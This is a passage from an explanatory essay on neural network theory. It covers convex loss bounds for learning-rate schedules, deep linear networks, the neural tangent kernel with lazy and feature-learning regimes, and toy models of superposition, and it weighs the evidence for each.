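For a constant schedule, S = T and N = 1 + (1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/(T − 1)). The sum in brackets grows roughly like the logarithm of T. At T = 10,000, N is about 10.8 and the bound is 3.28 × DG/√T. At T = 1,000,000, N is about 15.4 and the bound is 3.92 × DG/√T.

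Now suppose that the last 20% of the run is a cooldown. For long runs, Schaipp and colleagues estimate that the factor is at most

√(4/(1 + β) · [2 + ln((1 + β)/(1 − β))])

where β is the fraction of the run before the cooldown. With β = 0.8 this comes to about 3.05, however long the run is. They rounded upwards in several places, and the tighter sum that Bu and colleagues work out gives about 2.16. In their version, the whole cooldown adds only about 2 to N, and the constant stretch before it adds ln 9 ≈ 2.2. The cooldown removes the logarithm because the final steps, which were the most expensive, are now tiny.

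### How well the curves match

Nobody knows D or G for a real network, so Schaipp and colleagues set both to 1 and compared only the shapes of the predicted and measured loss curves. The measured curves came from a 210-million-parameter Llama-style language model. In both theory and practice, the loss drops suddenly when the cooldown begins, and its final value is close to the cosine result. The theory also implies that the best base learning rate for cosine is about twice the best one for WSD with a 20% cooldown, which agrees with earlier experiments.

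The bound shows the drop clearly only if the gradients don't shrink towards zero during training. In a smooth bowl they would shrink because the surface flattens near the bottom. The useful false model is therefore closer to the V shape of |x|, or to a bowl with persistent noise.

It is a little odd that the shapes match, because the theorem gives only an upper limit, and a convex loss could fall much faster. Schaipp and colleagues computed the worst convex loss for a run of 60 steps, and the resulting lower limit showed the same drop. They also ran gradient descent on a convex problem with two parameters and saw the drop in the actual loss. These examples show that the drop can occur without a neural network or the winding river valleys in the loss landscape that some researchers had used to explain it.

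Convexity alone isn't enough to get the match, however. A more standard theorem, with the same premise, limits the lowest loss that the run reaches at any time. With the best γ, the limit is

DG√(η₁² + … + η_T²)/(η₁ + … + η_T)

For a constant schedule this is 1.00 × DG/√T, and for a 20% cooldown it is about 1.03 × DG/√T. An engineer who relied on it would leave out the cooldown, and Schaipp and colleagues found that its curves look nothing like the measured ones. Both theorems are true of convex losses, but there was a good reason to prefer the first, because the measured curves show the current loss rather than the lowest so far. Still, someone who chooses among many theorems after seeing the curves may find one that fits by chance, so predictions about new runs are more convincing than a fit to existing curves.

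### Predictions about new runs

Schaipp and colleagues tested two such predictions. In the first test, an engineer has tuned the learning rate for a run of 50,000 steps, then decides to train for longer while keeping the 40,000 steps done before the cooldown. In the theory, the best base learning rate for a run of T steps is proportional to 1/√T, so the old rate is too high for the longer run. Under the theory, the learning rate for the remaining steps should be multiplied by 0.525 if the new run is twice as long, and by 0.375 if it is four times as long. These factors are lower than 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and 1/√4 = 0.5, presumably to compensate for the steps already taken at the higher rate.

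They tried this on networks with 124 million and 210 million parameters. Reducing the learning rate improved the final loss by about 0.01 compared with continuing at the old rate. Matching that small gain at the old rate would have taken about 6,000 more steps in the 100,000-step run and about 14,500 more in the 200,000-step run, or 6% and 7.25% more training. However, the loss fell more slowly after the reduction than the bound suggested.

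The second test was about switching schedules. The theory implies that the best base learning rate for a straight-line decay over the whole run is about e^0.7 ≈ 2 times the best one for a 20% cooldown, so an engineer who has tuned one schedule can switch to the other without a new search. On the 124-million-parameter network, the ratio of the best learning rates was very close to the prediction. The straight-line decay reached a loss of 2.9535, compared with 2.9660 for the best run with a 20% cooldown.

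This is good evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. To find the best learning rate for each cooldown length, they tried four values and fitted a curve whose formula came from the bound itself. Each result also came from a single run, and differences of about 0.01 would be more persuasive with repeated runs. But they found similar patterns when training an image classifier, so the agreement isn't limited to one language model.

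Schaipp and colleagues acknowledge two gaps between their theory and their experiments. The theorem covers SGD, but most of the runs used Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, and the image classifier used SGD with momentum. The theorem also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, and the researchers write that they can't explain why the theory still matches some observations so closely. In van Fraassen's terms, they accept the model for learning-rate schedules without believing that the loss is convex.

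### Convex after a while?

Bu and colleagues go further and claim that networks become "weakly convex" after a short period of training. They cite earlier measurements of the loss's curvature. At the start of training, the loss often curves strongly downwards in many directions, but these negative curvatures soon shrink until the positive ones dominate.

They also point out that the theorem only needs the inequality from the proof to hold between points that the run visits, and between those points and the minimum. This is a much weaker assumption than convexity everywhere, and the argument about swapping neurons doesn't refute it, since there is no reason to expect a training run to visit the reordered copies of the network.

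Their own experiments fit formulas to losses. They keep the shape of the bound but treat L(θ*), D and G as numbers to estimate from data, and say that they "renounce the physical meaning" of D and G. When they fitted the bound to the first half of a run, it predicted the second half well for image classifiers and small language models, with several schedules and training methods. For the final loss, they use the simpler law

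L(T) ≈ L∞ + Q/√T

which applies when the peak learning rate is also proportional to 1/√T. On language models with 100 million parameters, the law fits runs longer than about 2,500 steps, and they report extrapolating it 80-fold in training length. They also report extrapolating 70-fold in size, up to 7 billion parameters. The second claim needs more care. They carried the tuned learning rate over from the small network, but L∞ and Q depend on the size of the network in their formula, so the small network's losses don't fix the large one's.

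A good fit of this kind is only weak evidence about convexity. Bu and colleagues also fitted the law to the losses of an older family of language models, separately for each size, and found nearly straight lines. They estimate that L∞ is 2.016 for a network with about 3 billion parameters and 2.053 for one with 12.6 billion, but it should fall as networks get bigger if it is literally the lowest loss a network can reach. The exponent is uncertain too. Besiroglu and colleagues, who had reconstructed these losses, fitted them with a power of about 0.37 instead of ½, although they used one set of constants for all sizes.

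Some formulas that don't involve convexity predict the loss equally well. Wang and colleagues combine the total learning rate so far with a term for how the learning rate has recently fallen, and estimate the constants from data. After fitting their formula to runs with either a cosine or a WSD schedule, they predicted the loss under the other schedule with an average error below 1%. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) starts from a different formula for the loss and, when there is a maximum safe learning rate, derives a schedule that stays constant and then decays.

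### Changing the training to suit the theory

The simplest convex theorems apply to the average of all the parameter settings that a run has visited. After t steps, they limit the average's loss to a multiple of 1/√t above the minimum. Defazio (2026), in *ScheduleFree+*, says that this average performs terribly in ordinary training. His method drops the usual learning-rate schedule and computes each gradient at a point that is mostly the average, with a little of the latest setting mixed in. The average then serves as the trained network.

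With this method the loss follows the curve

L(t) ≈ a/√(t + b) + c

very closely after an initial period. Defazio trained a 500-million-parameter language model on 500 billion tokens (pieces of text), fitted a, b and c to the stretch between 5% and 15% of the run, and predicted the rest almost exactly. With his published constants and t in steps, the curve falls from about 2.33 to 2.22 over the fitted stretch and then to about 2.13 by the end. So the prediction covers a long time but only a modest further fall of 0.09, and he doesn't report how well other exponents would have done. It is still useful to know the result of a long run after paying for 15% of it.

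Engineers can redesign training to fit a theory's assumptions, which economists can't do with firms and profit maximisation. If ScheduleFree+ makes a network behave more like a convex problem, the theory becomes more accurate because the training has changed, so the improvement doesn't carry over to networks trained in the ordinary way. Defazio's remark about averages counts against full convexity in those networks, since the loss at the average of several points on a convex function can't be higher than the average of their losses. Averages taken only from the later part of an ordinary run often work well, which fits the claim that training becomes convex-like after a while.

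### Where the assumption holds

As a domain assumption, "the loss is convex" would exclude every network that anyone trains. Bu and colleagues begin to give a better one, which is that the training loss is convex-like along the path of training after an early period. They found that the law stops predicting the loss on new data when a network trains on the same examples so often that it starts to memorise them. They admit that they don't know why networks behave this way, or how many steps it takes before they do. This domain is still mostly a list of cases where the law has worked, as the domain of Friedman's formula for falling bodies would be without a theory of drag.

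*From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules* (2026) comes closer to such a theory. It reports experiments, at 124 million and 720 million parameters, in which the ranking of WSD and cosine reverses, which the bound used by Schaipp and colleagues fails to predict. The explanation is that the learning rate alone doesn't determine how much a step changes the network. If the weights grow during training, the same step turns them through a smaller angle, so the network can go through a partial cooldown even while the learning rate is constant. A bound based on the angle recovers the right ranking. It also assumes convexity, but on a sphere. An engineer can therefore measure the weights to find out in advance whether the simpler bound is likely to give the wrong ranking.

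Someone could also test the weaker assumption directly. Bu and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Zhou and colleagues which found that SGD follows a path satisfying the inequality between each point and the minimum. The inequality between pairs of visited points is just as easy to state. For a setting θ(s) saved earlier in the run and a later one θ(t), it requires

L(θ(t)) − L(θ(s)) ≤ ∇L(θ(t))·(θ(t) − θ(s))

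Bu and colleagues don't report checking this. If it holds for nearly all pairs after the first few thousand steps, the loss is approximately convex along the path, and the bound's success is much easier to explain. If it often fails, the bound works for some other reason, and engineers should be more careful about using it with a new training method.

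## Two ways of treating a network as linear

Theorists who use convex bounds simplify the loss and can ignore most of the network. Others simplify the network itself until they can solve the equations that describe its training. Simon and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One is to make the output linear in the input x. The network can then compute only very simple functions, but its training is still complicated. The other is to make the output linear in the parameters θ, which makes training simple while still letting the network compute complicated functions.

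### A network without nonlinearities

Between its layers, an ordinary network applies a nonlinear function to each activation. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A deep linear network leaves these functions out. With two layers, it computes

f(x) = W₂W₁x

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. Their product is a single matrix, so the extra layer doesn't let the network compute anything new. It does change how the network learns, since the loss isn't convex even with one weight per layer.

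Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, under certain assumptions, the training of a deep linear network splits into separate equations that can be solved exactly. Each equation describes one component of the task. A component pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the target outputs and has a strength s. The components are the singular vectors of the correlation between inputs and outputs, and the strengths are the singular values. For example, if a network is learning which properties go with which living things, and many properties separate animals from plants but only a few separate birds from fish, the animal–plant component has a larger s than the bird–fish component.

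The derivation assumes two layers, a squared-error loss and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It also assumes whitened inputs, meaning that they have equal variance and no correlation with one another. The initial weights must be small and aligned with the task, so that each component has its own route through the network. Let b be the weight on this route in the first layer and c the weight in the second. The network's current strength for the component is then a = bc, and the relevant part of the loss is ½(s − bc)². Gradient flow gives

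τ db/dt = c(s − bc)

τ dc/dt = b(s − bc)

where τ sets the time scale. By the product rule,

τ da/dt = (b² + c²)(s − a)

The last assumption is that the layers are balanced, with b = c. Then b² and c² both equal a, and

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

This is the equation for a population that grows until it runs out of food. While a is tiny it grows slowly, because its growth rate is proportional to its size. It then shoots up and levels off at s. Starting from a₀, it reaches half of s at time

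t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, the network has learned half of a component with s = 3 by time ln(2999)/6 ≈ 1.33, and half of one with s = 1 by time ln(999)/2 ≈ 3.45. At time 1.33, it has learned only 1.4% of the weaker component. If these are the only two components, the loss falls from 4.0 to 0.8 between times 1 and 1.5, but only from 0.45 to 0.38 between times 2 and 2.5. It drops again when the network learns the weaker component.

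A linear network with one layer instead follows the equation τ da/dt = s − a, so if it starts near zero, it has half learned both components at time 0.69. It can compute all the functions that the two-layer network can, so the order of learning must come from the second layer.

### What this explains

Simon and colleagues report that ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions before more complex ones. In the theory, several changes to training strengthen this tendency, including smaller initial weights. Reducing a₀ from a thousandth to a millionth changes the two half-way times to 2.49 and 6.91, and the gap between them grows from 2.1 to 4.4. Deep linear networks also show sudden drops in loss after long plateaus, and like ordinary networks, they depend strongly on their initial weights.

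Some of the assumptions are easy to check. From the equations for b and c, it follows that b² − c² never changes during training, so weights that start tiny stay close to balanced. If the difference has some other value k, the equation becomes

τ da/dt = √(k² + 4a²) · (s − a)

For large k the square root barely changes, and the network learns all its components at about the same relative rate, as a single layer does. So a theorist can add the imbalance back into the model and work out its exact effect. Similar quantities stay constant under gradient flow in ReLU networks, which gives some reason to expect this part of the analysis to carry over to them.

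The match with ordinary networks is mostly qualitative, though. In the linear network, s defines what counts as simple, but nobody has an equally clear definition for a language model. And a linear function can never do some quite basic things. Suppose a lamp should be on when exactly one of two switches is up. Any function of the form f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c satisfies

f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) = f(1, 1) + f(0, 0)

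but the lamp needs 1 + 1 on the left and 0 + 0 on the right. More layers or more data won't help. A researcher can therefore use deep linear networks to study the order in which a network learns things, but not to find out what a real network is able to compute or why it needs its nonlinearities.

### A tangent to the network

The other kind of linearization keeps the nonlinear functions and approximates the network near its initial parameters θ₀:

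f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

This is the start of a Taylor expansion, and the gradient is of the output, not the loss. The output can still depend on x in a complicated way.

For example, take f = w²x around w = 1. The derivative with respect to w is 2wx, so the linearized version is

f_lin = x + 2x(w − 1) = (2w − 1)x

At x = 1 and w = 1.1, the linear approximation gives 1.20, and the true value is 1.21. At w = 2, it gives 3 instead of 4. The error is (w − 1)²x, so it grows with the square of the distance that training moves the weight from 1.

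When gradient descent corrects the output on one input x′, the output on another input x changes too. In the linearized network, the size of this effect depends on

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

which is called the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. Jacot and colleagues introduced it in 2018. If K(x, x′) is large, the network treats the two inputs as similar, and whatever it learns about one also affects the other. For w²x, the kernel is 4w²xx′, or 4xx′ at w = 1.

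The kernel of a linearized network never changes, and this makes training easy to solve. If r is the list of errors on the training examples, then under gradient flow on a squared-error loss

dr/dt = −Kr

where K is now the table of kernel values for all pairs of training examples. If the network starts with an output of 0 and trains until the errors vanish, its prediction for a new input is

f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y

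where X is the list of training inputs and y the list of targets. Statisticians call this kernel regression. They can compute the answer directly, without training anything.

This model also predicts an order of learning, because some patterns of error shrink faster than others. So the fact that real networks learn simple things first doesn't favour the deep linear network over the linearized one. The plateaus in the loss do favour the deep linear network, because the linearized one can't produce them. With a fixed kernel, the loss is a sum of decaying exponentials, so it falls more and more slowly and can't stall and then drop.

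We can apply both models to the same network, since a two-layer linear network can also be linearized in its parameters. This replaces the factor 2a in the growth equation with the constant 2a₀. With a₀ = 0.001, the linearized version takes until time 346 to half learn either component, whereas the correct times are 1.33 and 3.45. It also fails to show that one component is learned before the other. The initial weights are so small that training has to change them enormously, and the linearization is inaccurate for such large changes.

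### Why width can make the tangent exact

In a very wide network, each weight may have to move only a little. Suppose we give each of p neurons its own weight wⱼ, start all of them at 1, and subtract the starting output:

f(x) = (1/√p) · Σ(wⱼ² − 1)x

If training raises f(1) from 0 to 1, it moves every weight by the same amount δ, because the neurons are all alike. This δ satisfies √p(2δ + δ²) = 1. The linearized network leaves out the δ² term and outputs 2√p·δ.

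The factor 1/√p keeps the output of a network with random weights at a reasonable size as the network grows. But we could also use 1/p, with a correspondingly higher learning rate. Then δ has to satisfy 2δ + δ² = 1, whatever the width. The true output is 1 in every row of this table:

| Neurons | Change in each weight (1/√p) | Linearized output (1/√p) | Change in each weight (1/p) | Linearized output (1/p) |
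|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.83 | 0.414 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.976 | 0.414 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.9975 | 0.414 | 0.83 |

With 1/√p scaling, the error shrinks like 1/√p and vanishes at infinite width, but with 1/p scaling it doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. In the network with 10,000 neurons, the kernel grows by 1% with 1/√p scaling and doubles with 1/p scaling.

In general, the hidden activations barely change during training under the 1/√p scaling, although many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. Theorists call this the lazy regime. Under 1/p, in the rich or feature-learning regime, the activations do change, and groups of neurons specialise in different properties of the input. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe the rich regime by tracking the whole population of neurons, much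 as a physicist tracks the density of a gas instead of its molecules.

Assuming infinite width is therefore not enough to make a definite prediction. Physicists have the same problem with a gas of infinitely many particles, where they must also say what happens to the volume. If the volume stays fixed, the density becomes infinite and the ideal gas law is useless. Similarly, a theorist who says only that width stops mattering beyond a certain point has left out a choice that determines whether the network's features can change.

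A network doesn't have to be extremely wide to be lazy, either. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 neurons learns to imitate one with three. When the larger network's output is multiplied by 0.1, its weights grow and line up with those of the three neurons. With a multiplier of 30, the loss still falls but the weights hardly move.

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, think that the division into lazy and feature-learning networks is too simple. They find that the change in each hidden neuron vanishes as width grows, but the total change doesn't. In the example with 1/√p scaling, each neuron's activation wⱼ² changes by 1/√p, so the vector of all p changes has length √(p · 1/p) = 1 at every width. The activations do change in this sense, but the kernel averages over all the neurons,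 so its change can still vanish with width, and the linearized predictions are no less accurate. Whether the features of a lazy network "stay fixed" therefore depends on how we measure the change.

The lazy limit is a poor guide to what a trained network has learned to detect. If a skin-lesion classifier has developed an internal ruler detector, a lazy model may reproduce its answers, but the lazy model does not develop such a detector during training.

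### How wide is wide enough?

*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews a theorem about two-layer ReLU networks with the 1/√p scaling. For any tolerance, the output of a sufficiently wide network will very probably stay within that tolerance of the kernel's prediction, for all inputs and throughout training. This is a strong result, but it doesn't specify how wide the network must be.

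*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) calculates the network widths required by a related theorem about how fast lazy training reduces the error. The theorem covers a two-layer network with the smooth function tanh, and Zhu wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof requires the random initial kernel to be close to its infinite-width average, which takes about 200 to 900 million neurons in Zhu's examples. It also requires the kernel to stay nearly constant during training. This takes 2.5 to 5.4 quadrillion neurons (a quadrillion is 10¹⁵) for 16 training inputs of 8 numbers each, and 10 to 55 quadrillion for 32 inputs of 16 numbers. The required width grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of training inputs, so doubling the inputs multiplies it by about 16 if nothing else changes.

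Zhu says that nobody trains networks this wide. But these widths are sufficient, not necessary, so a narrower network may also be close to its linearization. Similarly, a theorem could correctly guarantee the vacuum formula for any ball heavier than the Moon, and someone dropping a steel ball off a roof could still use the formula. A better way to find out whether a particular network is lazy is to compute its kernel before and after training and see how much the kernel has changed.

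Writing the proof for a computer also exposed an unstated assumption in the informal proofs about how to measure distance. The usual argument bounds the linearization error by multiplying the network's curvature by the square of the distance the parameters move. If we measure this distance by the largest change in any one neuron, the curvature can grow like √p, and the argument no longer shows that the error shrinks. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the argument gives the expected 1/√p. Zhu stresses that the failure of this method of proof doesn't show that linearization itself fails.

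### Comparing kernels with trained networks

In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested whether wide networks behave like kernel regression. They generated 1,000 data points with 15 inputs each, used two thirds of them for training, and repeated this 50 times. They trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 10,000 neurons, using a small learning rate, for 3,000 or 6,000 passes through the data. If the equivalence held well at this width, the networks and kernels should have made errors of similar size.

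| Method | Average error, one hidden layer | Average error, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| NTK (two versions) | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| NTK without bias terms | 0.081 | 0.084 |
| Kernel for an untrained network | 0.063 | 0.064 |

The networks' errors were about three times as large as those of most kernels. Adding a layer reduced the network's error by about 7%, but made almost no difference to two of the NTKs and slightly increased the error of the third. Liu and colleagues conclude that the equivalence doesn't hold well in practice.

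The gap is large, but it is hard to tell which assumption caused it. The theorem concerns a network that trains forever, and a network with a nearly fixed kernel learns some patterns very slowly, so part of the gap may come from stopping too early. The data also came from one of the NTKs, which makes kernel regression with that NTK the ideal method. This is fair for testing equivalence, but it doesn't show that kernels beat networks on real data. St-Arnaud and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lee and colleagues in which NTKs often did better than finite networks but usually worse than conventional convolutional networks, the standard type for images.

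Liu and colleagues also argue that the kernel for an untrained network shouldn't do as well as the NTK, because an untrained network has learned nothing. This argument is less convincing, because kernel regression learns from the data whichever kernel it uses. With this kernel, it corresponds roughly to training only the last layer. In Zhu's setting, the NTK is the sum of a part from the last layer's weights and a part from the earlier layers' weights. If the two kernels predict equally well, the part from the earlier layers probably adds little on these data. That wouldn't count against the equivalence.

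Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which means training it a little further on a new task, stays close to the linearized regime. This makes sense because the weights already work well and don't need to move far. For ordinary training from random weights, Simon and colleagues say that linearized networks often need too much data because they can't develop features suited to the task. The kernel also has uses that don't depend on infinite width. Huang and Deng say that researchers compute it to predict whether a network will train well and how fast, and to search for better architectures. They can do this even if the kernel later changes, because they only use it to describe the network at the start.

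### Do features have to change?

Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, disputes the usual explanation for the poor performance of NTKs, which is that their features are frozen. An infinitely wide layer with suitable random weights already contains every feature that training could produce. Moving some neurons from one feature to another has the same effect on the output as lowering the first feature's weight in the last layer and raising the second's. Sernau proves that a change to the last layer can replace any change to the earlier weights, so freezing the features is no handicap at infinite width.

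On this view, the standard NTK performs poorly mainly because it models training with SGD, while engineers mostly use Adam. Sernau derived a kernel for a method similar to Adam and tested it in a six-layer language model, replacing one type of layer with alternatives of the same width. The new kernel did about as well as an ordinary layer with frozen features. The standard NTK did worse than the frozen layer, so the lack of feature learning can't explain all of its weakness.

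This is a good argument against blaming everything on frozen features, but it doesn't show that features are unimportant in real networks. Sernau calls the experiments cursory and leaves open whether the new kernel catches up with an ordinary, unfrozen layer at very large widths. The proof also relies heavily on the width being infinite. If a useful feature requires the right sign on each of 100 weights, a random neuron has all the signs right with probability 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. An infinite layer would contain such a neuron but a real one almost certainly wouldn't, so infinite width doesn't approximate a large finite width here.

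Sernau argues that gradient descent on the last layer can find any improvement that changing the features would bring. Another problem with this argument, even at infinite width, is that two training methods that both bring a large network to a low loss may fit the training data in different ways and perform differently on new data. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that, for some tasks, nonlinear networks need fewer examples than kernel methods because they learn which directions in the input matter.

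### The harmonic oscillator defence

Simon and colleagues know that both kinds of linear network are unrealistic, and compare them to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists study because they can solve them exactly. The solutions suggest what to look for in more complicated systems. Simon and colleagues hope that studying such cases will lead to a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of training that makes precise predictions about averages, such as the loss, without following every weight. They accept temporary assumptions but want to derive them from the basic equations of training in the final theory. Weisberg would call these temporary assumptions Galilean idealizations.

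The comparison with the oscillator is a good one, because the usual treatment of a pendulum is also a linearization. For small swings, physicists replace the sine of the angle with the angle itself, which gives the period

T = 2π√(L/g)

for a pendulum of length L. The next term of the expansion multiplies this by 1 + θ²/16, where θ is the largest angle in radians. For a swing of 10 degrees to each side the correction is 0.2%. At 90 degrees the true period is about 18% longer than the simple formula gives. A physicist can therefore measure the angle and know in advance whether the formula will do.

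Theorists have calculated corrections for finite width, but there is no equally simple rule for estimating how wrong the lazy limit will be for a given language model. Simon and colleagues want the theory to be "humble", meaning explicit about where it breaks down, and they want people to teach its limitations along with its results. They expect it to fail in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, but this is only a rough guess, and it doesn't cover the lazy limit's failures in networks of ordinary size.

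They also name an assumption that much of this work depends on, the "Discretization Hypothesis". It holds that practical networks are noisy approximations to infinitely large ones, as a weather simulation on a grid approximates continuous air. If so, making a network finite should save money but generally make it perform worse. They admit that nobody has made the hypothesis precise or proved it, but they say that a general benefit of finite size would refute it if engineers couldn't get that benefit in any other way.

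The hypothesis also requires choosing which infinite network to use, and the feature-learning limit has a practical advantage. Its scaling rules, extended to networks of any depth, are known as the Maximal Update Parameterization. Engineers use them to tune the learning rate on a small network and then train a much larger one with it. The toy network shows roughly why this can work. With the 1/p scaling, each weight has to move by 0.414 whether there are 100 neurons or 10,000, so a learning rate tuned on the small network can also work on the large one once it is scaled with the width.

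## A toy model of how networks store more features than neurons

Linear networks and kernels describe how training changes a network. To find out what a trained network has learned, researchers have to interpret its activations, and the obvious place to start is single neurons. Some are easy to interpret, such as the neurons that respond to curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and neurons with one clear meaning seem rare in language models.

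In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation of how networks store more features than they have neurons, and built tiny networks to test it. The tiny networks serve as simplified models of large networks such as language models.

### The superposition hypothesis

Suppose a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with m neurons can have at most m directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more than m features, some directions must overlap, and an active feature will look like a slight activation of others. Elhage and colleagues call this effect interference, and they use "superposition" to mean representing more features than there are neurons.

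Superposition can be worth the interference if features are sparse, which means that each is rarely active. Most words in a text have nothing to do with Martin Luther King, so a feature for him seldom interferes with other features. A space with many dimensions also has room for many features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

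If a layer has more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron, so some neurons will be polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. If two neurons have activations (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, each responds to both features, yet two dimensions hold two features without interference. Finding polysemantic neurons therefore doesn't show that a network uses superposition.

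### The model and its assumptions

The input to the toy model is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. The model squeezes them into m numbers, h = Wx, and tries to recover the original list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each feature has its own column in the matrix W, and this column is the feature's direction in the hidden space. The biases b are adjustable offsets. Training minimises the weighted loss

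L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over features and inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

This setup makes several assumptions. The researchers generate the features themselves, so they know exactly what the features are, which nobody knows for a language model. In the basic experiments, each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The formula h = Wx represents every feature as a direction and adds the active ones together. The model's task is to reproduce its input, whereas a language model predicts the next piece of text and can discard information that doesn't help.

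Elhage and colleagues had trouble defining a feature. They settled on defining it as a property of the input to which any sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and one hidden dimension. Each feature is active with probability p.

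The model can give its only dimension to the first feature, with W = [1, 0]. It then reproduces x₁ perfectly and has to guess x₂. The best guess is the average, p/2, and the expected loss is the variance of x₂:

p/3 − p²/4

The network can instead store the features in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and no bias. The hidden number is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0, the outputs are 0.6 and 0. Both are correct, because the ReLU turns the second output from −0.6 into 0. If x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, the outputs are 0.4 and 0, and each is wrong by 0.2.

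In general, both outputs are wrong by the smaller of the two inputs. When both features are active, the square of the smaller one is 1/6 on average. This happens with probability p², so the expected loss is

p² · 2 · 1/6 = p²/3

Sharing the dimension gives a lower loss when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, which is true when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss from sharing is about 0.003, roughly a ninth of the 0.031 loss from storing one feature.

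The ReLU is essential to sharing. Without it, each active feature would also appear with a minus sign in the other feature's output. Even with the best biases, the loss from sharing would be 2(p/3 − p²/4), twice the loss from storing only one feature, however sparse the features were.

Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case exactly for a model without biases and found a solution that Elhage and colleagues had missed. When the features are often active and both features matter, the model gives them nearly the same direction and outputs their average. He found that the best weights shift gradually as the features become sparser. So 4/7 is the boundary between two pure strategies, and the best weights may lie between those strategies.

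Larger versions behave similarly. A model with two dimensions and five features of differing importance stores only the two most important if the features are always active. If each is active 20% of the time, it stores four, in two opposite pairs. At 10% it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. In models with hundreds of features, Elhage and colleagues found triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. They said this looked "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was partly a quirk of the toy model. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who repeated several of the experiments, found that the conditions for superposition were quite different with nonlinear functions other than ReLU.

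The same group also trained a version to compute the absolute value of each feature. The absolute value of x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the simple method takes two neurons per feature, and 40 neurons would cover 20 features. When they trained a model with 40 neurons on 100 very sparse features, every neuron became polysemantic and the model used superposition to approximate the answers. Researchers dispute how far this extends. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) challenges the claim that another toy model computes in superposition.

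### Features that occur together

Independence is a heuristic assumption in Musgrave's sense, since Elhage and colleagues began to relax it themselves. In the two-feature case we can work out how much depends on it. Suppose that each feature is still active 10% of the time, but the two are always active together or never active together. The table gives the expected loss when the model stores them in opposite directions, stores only one, or stores their average:

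| When the features are active | Opposite directions | Only one | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.003 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Always together | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.008 |
| Never together | 0 | 0.031 | 0.033 |

If the features always occur together, opposite directions are the worst of the three choices, even though each feature is just as sparse as before. The average, which combines the two features into one, is best. This agrees with what Elhage and colleagues found in slightly larger models. Features that never co-occur tended to end up opposite each other. Features that always co-occur ended up at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't, and they merged when there was very little room.

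Real features are correlated, as the words in a newspaper article are. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced the artificial inputs with lists of which words occur in pieces of internet text. They conclude that the standard account, which treats interference as noise that the network must minimise and filter out, is incomplete for realistic data. In their models, features with related meanings form clusters, and some features form circles, especially if training also pushes the weights towards zero. Researchers had already seen both patterns in language models, but the model with independent features didn't explain them.

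Sparse features can still share dimensions when they aren't independent, but the model's claim about how they are arranged no longer holds. A researcher who expects overlaps between features to be meaningless noise may be relying on the assumption of independence, which was made for convenience.

### What the toy model can establish

The toy model shows that superposition can arise in ordinary training, and under what conditions. In the web version of the paper, Elhage and colleagues add that superposition is the "ground truth" of these small networks, not just a useful description. That is fair, because they chose the features and can read W directly. They wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize" to real networks, but guessed that superposition would carry over and that the regular shapes might not.

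There is some evidence for the toy model in a real network. The model predicts more polysemantic neurons where features are rarer, and in InceptionV1 these neurons are more common in later layers, which detect more specific and presumably rarer things. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives two rival explanations for some of the observations behind the superposition hypothesis. One is incidental polysemanticity, in which a neuron picks up two features by accident even though the network has enough neurons to give each its own. The other is that how researchers describe a neuron can depend on which texts they use to study it.

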